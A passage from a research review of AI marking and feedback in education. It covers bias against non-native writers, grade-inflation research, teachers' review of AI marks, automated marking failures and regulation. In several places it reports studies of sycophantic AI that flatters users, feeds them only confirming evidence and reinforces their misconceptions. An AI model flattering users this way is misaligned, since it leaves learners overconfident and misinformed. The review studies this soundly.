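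Within each band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays to a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. The mix of languages in the extra training did not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the training essays, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

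Gayed suggests that the model may be biased against features of writing that come from a first language, or that the European group's essays may really be better within each broad band. Gayed's figures fit the second explanation well. The languages whose speakers had the most essays in the top band were also the ones the model scored most generously, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Hindi speakers, for instance, had the second-highest share of top-band essays and received higher scores than average for their band. If a group writes better overall, its essays will probably tend to be near the top of each band. The gap could therefore mostly reflect a real difference in quality, though this does not rule out bias.

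### Can a model tell who wrote an essay?

If a model isn't told which group a student belongs to, it would need to pick up clues from the writing to treat groups differently. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to guess the gender and first-language background of American school pupils from essays on six topics. It offered a guess about gender in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the topic, and was usually right when it did.

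GPT-4o nearly always offered a guess about whether a pupil was a native English speaker, and it was right about 82% of the time. About 90% of the pupils were native speakers, so on five of the six topics a model that always answered "native" would have been right more often. The exception was an essay about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time.

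Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the essays in separate sessions. Its marks showed almost no gender bias. Among pupils whose language background it had guessed correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers do not say plainly whether the non-native speakers' marks were too high or too low. It is also unclear whether recognising these writers as non-native caused the larger errors. Essays that are easy to identify as non-native probably contain more language mistakes, and GPT-4o may be less accurate on them for that reason. The researchers cite an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias by gender or first language.

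Experiments that change only the style avoid this problem. In the one by Jadhav and colleagues, Qwen and Llama both penalised non-native phrasing in essays, and Qwen also took an average of 0.4 marks out of 10 off mathematics answers with such phrasing. The researchers suggest that models may associate informal writing with poor content because they learned mostly from formal text. Qwen penalised non-native phrasing in essays less than Llama did, possibly because its training text covered more languages.

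Dialect may cause similar problems. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models answered questions less accurately when the questions were worded in African American English. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. A model that has trouble understanding a dialect could undervalue an argument written in it, although the study did not test marking.

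### Do marks and feedback show the same bias?

Bias in marks is not consistently in the same direction as bias in feedback. The two seem most similar for English learners. Models given the label "English learner" wrote more about language errors, and other models gave lower marks for non-native phrasing.

The results for Black students conflict. In the Stanford experiment, feedback became warmer when students were explicitly labelled as Black, but in Hardy's example ChatGPT's mark fell. In the ETS test, GPT-4o was given no label, and its marks were below the human marks by about the same amount for Black and White students. Girls received warmer comments in the Stanford experiment, while GPT-4o's marks in the study by Yang and colleagues hardly differed by gender.

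These comparisons are weak because the studies used different models, and most of the research on marks did not use labels. Tan and colleagues asked only for feedback, so their experiment does not show whether the warmer comments would have come with higher marks. In Hardy's example, ChatGPT gave both comments and a mark, and the harsher comments came with the lower mark. It reported "several" spelling and grammar errors in the White student's story and "numerous" errors in the Black student's identical one.

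## What does generous assessment do to learning?

Generous grading by teachers seems to reduce learning slightly, but nobody has shown whether generous marks or comments from a language model do the same. In the closest experiment, candid AI feedback led people to add more to their drafts than mildly flattering feedback did, but their final drafts were no better. Studies of human grading, which tracked students for much longer, link high average grades to lower test scores, college enrolment and earnings, but also find that teachers who fail fewer students help some weak students finish school.

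The usual worry is that an inflated mark or a softened comment makes students think their work is better than it is, so they put in less effort or revise less, and learn less as a result. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) makes a similar theoretical argument, that praise from an AI first strengthens people's belief in their own abilities but can lead to overconfidence and less self-correction when it is repeated and excessive.

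Any step in this chain could fail. A student who gets 68 for an essay worth 58 may not believe the mark, or may be encouraged by it and work harder. Skipping a revision also does little harm if the revision would have taught the student nothing.

| Step | What researchers have tested with AI |
|---|---|
| Generous assessment raises the student's opinion of the work | How agreeable models affect confidence, mostly outside coursework |
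| A higher opinion reduces effort or revision | How flattering comments affect revision, but not how inflated AI marks do |
| Less effort or revision reduces learning | How AI help affects revision and later performance, but not how generous assessment does |

### Confidence without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the first step by asking 557 people to find the rule behind the number sequence 2-4-6 with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people can easily guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the later sequences.

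| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used ordinary GPT-5.1 became more confident, although almost none of them found the rule. People given random sequences found it most often, but about 70% of them still failed. The confidence figure for this group is less certain, because 16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess.

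Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person updates a belief:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀)

Here h is a possible rule, d₀ is the first sequence and d₁ is the next one. The new belief in h is proportional to the old belief multiplied by how likely h makes the new sequence. If the chatbot draws its sequences from the true rule, repeated updates lead towards the truth. If it draws them from the user's guess, they contain no new information about the truth. Averaged over all the guesses people might make, the new belief equals the old one:

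E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Each person still becomes more certain. Suppose a student thinks the rules "rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and guesses the first. The chatbot offers 8-10-12. If that sequence is ten times as likely under "rising by two", a student who treats it as independent evidence will raise the probability of the guess from 50% to 91%. A second such sequence raises it to 99%, although the chatbot chose both sequences only because of the student's guess.

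Praise may matter less than this choice of evidence. Another group's chatbot praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of the group found the rule, about twice the share among those using ordinary GPT-5.1. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their views and more likely to consider themselves better than average in traits such as intelligence. One-sided facts caused the increase in certainty, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A model that lists only the evidence for a student's thesis may therefore do more harm than one that calls the thesis great and then raises the best objection to it.

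The effect on confidence also appears outside puzzles, and it can last. In two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a sycophantic model made participants surer that they were right in personal conflicts. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. Giving people feedback as they worked reduced the effect but did not remove it.

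*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) used the task most like coursework, in which novices tried to debug machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic model reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, and they performed worse. Most did not notice the sycophancy, so students may not be able to correct for it themselves.

Leaving out a correction can also harm learning, even when the feedback contains no flattery. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people rated how strongly they believed common misconceptions about psychology, then talked to an AI. Their average belief rating was 50.7 after the AI confronted their strongest misconception, compared with 85.9 after a neutral conversation. This was the immediate effect, and it could fade.

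### Does flattering feedback reduce revision?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide the most direct test of the second step. They randomly assigned 198 adults in the United States to one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. The candid version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The mildly flattering version looked for reasons the user might be right and criticised gently. The strongly flattering version put agreement first even when the user was wrong. The ordinary version had no special instructions.

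Each person wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, asked the model for feedback at least twice and then submitted a revised version. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version of the model had given the feedback.

| Version | Words added | Gain in mark |
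|---|---|---|
| Candid | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.8 | 0.24 |

The candid version led people to add about eight more words than the mildly flattering one, a statistically significant difference. There was no reliable difference in how much of the text people changed. After adjustment for the first drafts, the final marks were almost the same in all four groups. The margins of error are compatible with a difference of about 0.2 points from the ordinary version, but not a much larger one.

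The experiment may understate the effect of flattery on revision. Everyone had to ask for feedback twice, so nobody could hand in the first draft after reading one compliment. The emails were also short and fairly easy to write. Naveed and Fain do not report how good people thought their own drafts were, so their results do not show whether flattery changed that opinion.

The ordinary version was already flattering, so the experiment in effect compared one candid model with three flattering ones. In a separate test with arguments, mathematics and poems, the ordinary version's comments were more positive in 79.5% of untied comparisons when the user claimed to have written the work. The rate was about 81% for both flattering versions and 64.4% for the candid one.

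Students might not choose the candid version. In another study by the same researchers, 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions. They gave the candid version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one, and were also less satisfied with it. The candid version differed in both tone and willingness to disagree, so it is unclear which one people disliked.

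Tone may not be the main influence on whether people revise. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), writers received reviews with a high or low overall score, and with or without an AI-written positive summary. When participants explained what had influenced their revisions, 14 mentioned the reviewers' expertise or effort, and five mentioned the tone.

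### Do better revisions lead to more learning?

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Michigan that measured both revision and learning. The researchers built FeedbackWriter, a tool that helps teaching assistants comment on essays. For each rubric item, it finds the relevant sentences, checks whether the essay meets the requirement and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can accept, edit or reject each suggestion before the student sees it.

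The trial involved 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course. On the first assignment, half the students received feedback that assistants wrote with FeedbackWriter, and the other half received feedback that assistants wrote without it. The groups swapped for the second assignment. Average scores rose from 47% to 69% between drafts with FeedbackWriter and from 50% to 67% without it. After adjustment for differences between students, assistants and first drafts, FeedbackWriter's advantage was half a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile.

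FeedbackWriter comments contained about as much praise as the comparison comments, roughly 0.4 pieces per essay. They were longer (286 words compared with 157), suggested more solutions (5.5 per essay compared with 4.8), and more often had a supportive tone (97% compared with 81%). Students can therefore revise well after kind feedback if it also shows them what to fix, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the tone from that of the extra advice.

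GPT-4o scored the drafts with the same rubric-based procedure that FeedbackWriter uses. This could favour the FeedbackWriter group, because its feedback directed students to the points the scorer looked for. As a check, a human expert made 2,100 judgements on 60 essays, and GPT-4o matched 84.6% of them.

The better revisions did not lead to reliably higher scores on a later test of the same economics, where students averaged 59% with FeedbackWriter and 56% without it. The statistical model held the quality of the final draft constant, which would hide any benefit that came through better revision. But the expected benefit is only about half a percentage point, because FeedbackWriter raised draft quality by about 5 percentage points and each extra point predicted only 0.09 more on the test.

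Lu and colleagues suggest that students practised each idea too few times to learn much. The trial showed a reliable improvement only in the revisions, although Michigan Engineering's announcement, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, states that AI can help "improve learning outcomes". The small link between revision and test scores also suggests that a student who skips one revision because of a flattering comment may lose little. The loss could be larger if this happened on every assignment, and it would be uneven if models criticise some groups' essays less.

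Other trials also found that feedback can improve students' current work without having lasting effects. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes one in which AI feedback improved revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with no feedback, and raised motivation for future writing by 0.36. In another, students received AI feedback in the first half of each module (72 tasks) but not in the second half (69 tasks). Nearly all the benefits disappeared when students worked without it.

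*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania study, was more encouraging. It found that people who had practised writing with AI wrote better a day later, although they had put in less effort. The third step of the chain, from less effort to less learning, therefore does not always hold. However, the study tested people after only a day, and it examined help with writing rather than over-generous assessment of it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also found that undergraduates learned more with access to AI, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. But their study time was fixed, and students at home may spend the time they save on something else.

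Trials of AI across a whole course cannot isolate the effect of lenient marking. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a 2025 trial with 193 teachers in Turkey. Students whose teachers had access to an AI assistant became less motivated, while average achievement did not change. The teachers mainly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams, so the result is weak evidence about generous marking. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that instructor-designed tools raised scores on AI-proof exams by 0.32 standard deviations, but this trial does not isolate the effect of leniency either.

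### When teachers grade generously

Economists have studied lenient teachers for more than two decades. In an early study, described in Education Next's *The Gentleman’s A*, David Figlio and Maurice Lucas followed pupils in grades 3 to 5 in a Florida county during the 1990s. They measured each teacher's toughness by comparing the grades the teacher gave with pupils' results on the state test. They then used a different test to measure how much the same pupils learned as they moved between tough and easy graders.

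Pupils gained about a fifth of a school year more when their teacher graded one standard deviation more strictly. Those who started more than about 0.8 standard deviations below average in reading, or 0.9 in mathematics, showed no detectable benefit or harm. NBER's *School Style Can Raise Achievement*, a summary of the same research, also reports that pupils with tough graders had fewer disciplinary problems.

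Parents' help may explain part of the benefit of tougher grading. In a survey of families with one child in fourth grade and another in fifth, parents spent more time helping the child who had the tougher teacher. They did not see the tougher teachers as better, and were 50% more likely to give a B or below to tough graders than to easy graders.

Later research by Seth Gershenson and colleagues found similar effects among older pupils. *Tough love* (Mahnken, 2023) reports that eighth- and ninth-graders with stricter mathematics teachers scored higher in Algebra I and kept their advantage in later mathematics courses. The Fordham Institute's *Great Expectations* (2020) presents strict grading as one way for teachers to hold high expectations.

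But strict graders may simply be better teachers. Both groups of researchers counted a teacher as strict if their pupils did better on an outside test than other teachers' pupils with the same grade, but good teaching would produce the same pattern. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) recalculated these measures with data from Los Angeles and Maryland and found that they correlated at 0.67 to 0.76 with how much teachers raised test scores.

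Denning and colleagues therefore reversed the calculation. They predicted each student's grade from test scores, past grades and other characteristics, and treated the part that depended on the teacher as inflation. They measured a teacher's tendency to raise grades on average separately from the tendency to turn fails into passes. In simplified form, they then estimated:

outcome = θ₁(average inflation) + θ₂(passing inflation) + δ₁(effect on test scores) + δ₂(effect on behaviour and progress) + student characteristics

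The δ terms account for how good the teacher is in other ways, so θ₁ and θ₂ estimate the effect of the grading itself. The table shows the effect of one year with mathematics and English teachers who inflate grades by one standard deviation more.

| Outcome | Higher average grades | Fewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score the next year, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | no effect |
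| English score the next year, Los Angeles | −0.021 standard deviations | no effect |
| Finishing high school within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 percentage points | +0.5 (weak evidence) |
| Finishing high school within five years, Maryland | −0.1 percentage points | +0.2 |
| College enrolment a year after school, Maryland | −0.6 percentage points | no effect |

Grade inflation has small effects on test scores. Having teachers who were one standard deviation better at raising scores improved the next year's mathematics result by 0.118 standard deviations, about five times as much as inflation lowered it. The effect of inflation was even smaller in Maryland, where high schools gave fewer standardised tests.

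Former students of teachers with higher average grades also earned $56 to $145 less a year over the first six years after school. The paper's headline estimate is that one such teacher reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching, or about $2,300 for each of a typical 92 students. This estimate assumes that the early percentage loss continues for a whole career.

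The schools did not assign students to teachers at random, so the students may still differ in ways the researchers could not measure. But studies with other designs support the main finding. Denning and colleagues cite a study of the US Naval Academy, which does assign students to instructors at random. Students of instructors who gave higher grades tended to do worse in later courses. Another study found that a more lenient grading policy in North Carolina reduced attendance and college admission test scores for some students.

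### Who benefits from a generous grade?

For a student close to failing, a lenient grade can prevent a larger setback. In US high schools, a student who fails a required class must retake it or leave without a diploma. In the study by Denning and colleagues, teachers who turned more fails into passes reduced the share of students who repeated a year by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland. The benefits were greater for students whose earlier grades were below the median.

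These students did not learn measurably more. Such teachers increased enrolment in two-year college programmes but reduced enrolment in and graduation from bachelor's programmes. Earnings rose slightly for the first three years after school. The researchers suggest that the diploma itself has some value to employers, which fades as they find out what the worker can do.

Denning and colleagues also cite evidence that students who receive higher grades by chance benefit in the long term. This is consistent with the harm from lenient teachers. A lucky grade gives one student an advantage over others without changing what anyone expects to need for an A, whereas a teacher known for easy grades gives the whole class less reason to study.

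In theories of grading standards, too, a higher standard can motivate students who are able to reach it and discourage those who aren't. That fits the Florida results, where the weakest pupils gained nothing from tough graders. A teacher could therefore reasonably encourage a struggling student and let a borderline pass stand, while being strict about what earns an A. But a student who barely passes may then fail the next course if it depends on this one.

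### Would generous marking by a model have the same effects?

The teachers in these studies graded their students for a year, and the grades counted. Students could learn what a teacher expected and decide how hard to work before handing anything in. A chatbot's comment on a draft usually comes after the student has done most of the work, and has no official consequences. It may affect the revision, but it can't weaken the incentive to work for a grade unless the student expects a similar grade from the real marker. The research on teachers is more relevant when a model awards marks that count.

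Even then, models can distort marks in a way that lenient teachers may not. A teacher who adds five marks to everything still rewards improvement. But if a model compresses its marks, as those tested by Corsi and colleagues did, a student who works hard to improve from a 55 to a 65 might see little change in their mark. Compression can therefore weaken the incentive to work even when marks are not inflated on average. It could also give strong students less than they deserve while turning some fails into passes, the kind of leniency that helped weak students in Los Angeles and Maryland.

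Students may also respond differently when they know a comment comes from a machine. In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, 52 advanced learners of Chinese received identical AI feedback on an essay. Half believed an experienced teacher had written it. Those who knew it came from an AI made reliably more changes, although they did not rate it more highly. The researchers suggest that people worry less about being judged by an AI and feel freer to make their own decisions. If so, criticism from a model may prompt more revision than the same words from a teacher, and students could lose more when a model leaves it out.

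Students can now also use AI to get a good grade without doing the work. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* points out that even students who cared only about their grades used to learn something, because they had to read, search and write to earn them. The paper suggests that grade inflation may push students to seek distinction outside their courses and hand their coursework to AI to save time. The students in Los Angeles, whose records end in 2013, could not do that, so their results may underestimate the effect of generous grades on learning today.

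## Do teachers and institutions catch marks that are wrong?

Teachers catch some wrong marks but often correct them only partly. In a 2026 experiment, teachers reviewed a mark that was three points too high, and their revised marks were still nearly two points off on average. Whether they thought the original mark came from a colleague or an AI made no reliable difference. When the original mark was too low, they got closer to the correct one, but not as close if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Exam organisations have also missed wrong marks, in one case for two years.

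### Reviewing a mark that is already wrong

For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject with five answers, a list showing which were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10.

The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark of 5, and the rest that an algorithmic grading system had. They also varied the number of right answers. Work with four right answers deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh, while work with one deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark in either direction. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

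| Mark shown | Fair mark | Remaining error, "colleague" | Remaining error, "AI" | Adjusted effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (could be chance) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

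The result for lenient marks is much less precise. The margin of error runs from −0.63 to +0.41, so the AI label could have made teachers noticeably better or worse at correcting them. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect differed reliably between harsh and lenient marks.

In Goulas and colleagues' averages, teachers removed only about 40% of the three-point error in lenient marks labelled as AI's, leaving an error of 1.81 points. The paper nevertheless says that teachers returned these marks to the fair grade. Teachers removed 36% of the error when they thought a colleague had given the lenient mark. For harsh marks, they removed 47% with the AI label and 54% with the colleague label.

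This doesn't prove that teachers are worse at spotting generous marks than harsh ones. As the technology site Silicon Canals points out, a general habit of marking upwards would bring teachers closer to the fair mark of 8 and further from the fair mark of 2. Every group saw a mark of 5 before marking the exercise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing that mark from the teachers' own generosity. Some teachers may have felt that a student who attempted all five parts deserved more than 2.

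### Why would a harsh AI mark survive?

Co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou suggested in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. After giving their marks, the teachers rated the source of the original mark on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and clarity of reasoning. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so the percentages cannot be added.

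This explanation has weaknesses. The teachers gave their ratings after they had marked the work, so those who had accepted the 5 had a reason to rate its source highly. The paper also reports that teachers considered the AI less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, although the gap was smaller when it was harsh. The smaller gap could help explain why the AI label affected harsh marks differently from lenient ones, but it doesn't explain why teachers accepted a harsh mark more readily from an AI than from a colleague they considered more able.

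The AI label had a reliable effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, teachers with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and teachers who rated their technological skills highly. In these groups it added 0.44 to 0.53 points to the remaining error. It had no reliable effect among older teachers, teachers with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, or teachers less confident with technology. The margins of error overlap for some of these comparisons, so the groups may not really differ.

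Teachers were subject to this effect even though they distrusted AI. On a scale from −5 to 5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03, and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.33. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

Teachers in this task only had to count the right answers on a list, which is easier than real marking. But they also had little at stake, because the mark didn't belong to a real student. The typical teacher finished the whole survey in about seven minutes. Teachers may check more carefully when they know the student, and less carefully when they have 40 scripts to mark by a deadline.

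Even so, the results suggest that a quick human review would leave much of a model's leniency uncorrected. In the UK psychology study by Corsi and colleagues, models marked the weakest assignments an average of 11.6 points higher than the examiners did. If reviewers removed 40% of that, the marks would still be about seven points too high. The same models marked First-class work too low, and the Greek teachers corrected that kind of error less when they thought it came from an AI.

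### Which marks do people check?

Reviewers can avoid relying on the AI's marks by marking everything themselves. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI grader started by grading every test and comparing their grades with the AI's, which saved them no time.

Some participants chose which tests to check, looking at those with zero or full points, unusual answers or borderline grades. One group looked for students who had failed because the AI gave them too few points. Checking extreme marks works badly if a model compresses its marks toward the middle. If a weak essay deserves 45 but receives 57, its mark looks ordinary and this check would miss it.

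Students also check their marks. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary school students questioned AI scores, especially when positive comments came with a low grade, and teachers stepped in to explain. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) also reports that students did not passively accept AI feedback. But a student has much less reason to question a mark that is too high, so complaints are a poor safeguard against inflation.

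### AI marking in schools, universities and public exams

According to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, Texas has used scoring engines since December 2023 for most written answers in STAAR, its school tests. The engines are trained on answers that people have already scored, so this is not zero-shot marking. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts. The engine alone scored about 72% of them.

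People scored the rest, which included a random sample of about 10% of answers, along with unusual answers and those on which the engine had low confidence. Their scores became the final ones. They did not see the engine's score, which avoids the problem in the Greek experiment, where every teacher saw the wrong mark first. But if the engine gives an ordinary-looking answer the wrong score with high confidence, people are likely to catch the error only if the answer is in the random sample.

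Some Texas teachers also use AI in class. One told The Austin Chronicle that they had an AI score a practice essay because a machine would score the real test.

New Zealand's national exam authority, NZQA, has used AI to help mark a literacy writing assessment since 2025. In *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, NZQA says it uses AI to produce results faster, and describes the human marking and quality checks used alongside it. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) examines how the system performed in rounds from 2025 and 2026.

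Universities vary more. Fischer (2025), in *How should assessors use AI for marking and feedback?*, noted in August 2025 that many institutions had banned generative AI. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, reported that by November 2026 learning platform companies were advertising built-in AI grading. Copeland, a quality assurance manager at a London business school, says the workload tempts lecturers to use it. Reading 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words on each comes to 85,000 words for a single assignment.

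### Marking failures

In 2025, an AI system in Massachusetts gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's school tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in July that some scores did not match the essays. A district official re-marked three of the essays. Two scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state blamed a temporary technical issue and had the affected essays rescored.

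People were already double-marking 10% of the essays. If they chose these at random, they would have seen about 140 of the faulty marks among 75,000. Human markers often disagree by a point or two, so a random check can show that scores are sound on average and still miss a fault that affects one essay in 500. The teacher had the advantage of knowing what the student could do.

In June 2026, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, fined Cambridge English £875,000 for errors in IELTS, an English test that universities use for admissions. Times Higher Education's *IELTS test provider fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026) reports that 93,865 of 7.7 million tests, or about 1.2%, had wrong results. The errors occurred in the automated marking of the listening and reading papers from August 2023 to September 2025. The case is evidence of how long an automated marking fault can go uncorrected,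 but it doesn't show how language models judge essays.

It can also be hard to tell whether a machine is at fault. EdSurge's *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (2024) reports that some Texas districts were alarmed by how many students scored zero on written answers after the state introduced automated scoring. The state had also recently redesigned the test, and nobody had established the cause of the zeros.

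These cases do not show how often AI marks are inflated. The clearest error in Massachusetts was a zero for a good essay, which a teacher would be more likely to question than a 4 for a weak one.

### What does "within one point" leave out?

Companies that sell AI graders often publish accuracy figures. In November 2026, CoGrader announced that its grader for Texas practice tests had scored 98.3% of 1,764 answers within one point of the official score (EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point*, 2026). This measure, called adjacent agreement, doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low.

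The grader matched the official score exactly on 80.4% of answers. It was off by one point on about 316 answers and by more on 30. The announcement does not give the direction of these errors, so the marking could have been lenient, harsh or a mix of both.

| Possible errors in the 316 answers | Average bias they would cause | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| All one point too high | +0.18 points | 98.3% |
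| All one point too low | −0.18 points | 98.3% |
| Half too high and half too low, at random | 0 | 98.3% |
| Weak half too high, strong half too low | 0 | 98.3% |

In the first case, 316 students would each receive a point they had not earned. The bias is only 0.18 points because it is averaged over all the answers, including those with no error.

A single point can also be most of the scale. CoGrader's figures were 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays, which implies that about 62% of the test was short answers. In the state's spring 2024 reading and language arts tests, short answers were worth at most one or two points. On a one-point question, any possible score is within one point of the correct one. On a two-point question, a grader that gave every answer a 1 would also be within one point 100% of the time.

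The exact-match rate is more impressive, since the company found that pairs of trained Texas raters gave the same score to 63% to 75% of answers. But the test answers came from scoring guides and training materials that Texas had published, and the grader uses the published guides for calibration. A fair test would need answers that were not in the calibration materials. The published answers may also be clearer examples of each score than a teacher would find in an ordinary class.

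Texas's report on its engine includes a standardised mean difference, which compares the average machine and human scores and so shows the direction of bias. But an average can hide errors in individual scores. The Hechinger Report describes research by Tate's team in which ChatGPT's scores did not differ from human scores across a population but were less accurate for individual students. Tate advises schools to ask companies how often the AI and a human give exactly the same score. To detect leniency, a school would also need to know how many scores were too high and too low at each level of quality.

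Teachers who use CoGrader review each score and make the final decision, so they start from the AI's score, as the teachers in Greece did. CoGrader estimates that reviewing takes two or three minutes per essay instead of five.

### What regulators require

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker of work for the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels but not degrees. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. The rule also applies when a school or college marks the work itself.

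*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson), a working paper Ofqual published in January 2026, argues that agreement with human markers is not enough to justify using an AI system, because the system may copy their faults or respond to features unrelated to what the exam is meant to measure. It calls for evidence specific to each qualification, and for more evidence where the stakes are higher or the AI has more influence on the result. It also lists fairness and the ability to contest a decision among the UK's principles for AI.

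Williamson leaves open whether people need to mark every answer a second time, mark a sample, or only monitor the statistics. For work marked in schools and colleges, the exam board NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* says assessors must review all submissions and remain accountable for the marks. This rule makes clear who is responsible, but an assessor could follow it and still leave a lenient mark largely unchanged.

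Universities set their own rules, and the University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* require external examiners to consider samples of work if AI has supported marking that counts towards a degree. But external examiners can miss differences in standards, as they did in the department that SEDA described.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but they generally come with safeguards such as the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. The effect would probably be significant enough if a mark made a student fail a degree, but not if it was for a practice quiz.

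A token human check may not be enough to avoid the legal limits on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than the original Article 22 did, but keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

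The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the Act does not quantify. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these systems.

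Under the Act, a system that only checks a teacher's finished grading for departures from their usual pattern may fall outside the high-risk category, provided that it does not replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review.

### Trust and the human marker

Students and staff may not accept AI marking even when legal safeguards are in place. OPRAISE held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students from the three universities in its study. Participants described marking as part of a social contract, in which students put effort into their work and academics read it and respond. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. A Manchester Metropolitan student asked who was learning if both students and teachers used AI.

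Trust was already low among staff, who suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs, and among students, who were unsure that their courses were good value or that university processes were fair. Participants tolerated differences between human markers more than differences between a human and an AI. Many welcomed human subjectivity, though some thought AI could remedy it.

One member of staff objected that AI has no access to the conversations and ideas a student has shared with a teacher. Participants valued the relationship between teacher and student, and knowing the student can make feedback more useful. But it may also sometimes bias marks, as it may have done when supervisors graded their own students' research reports.

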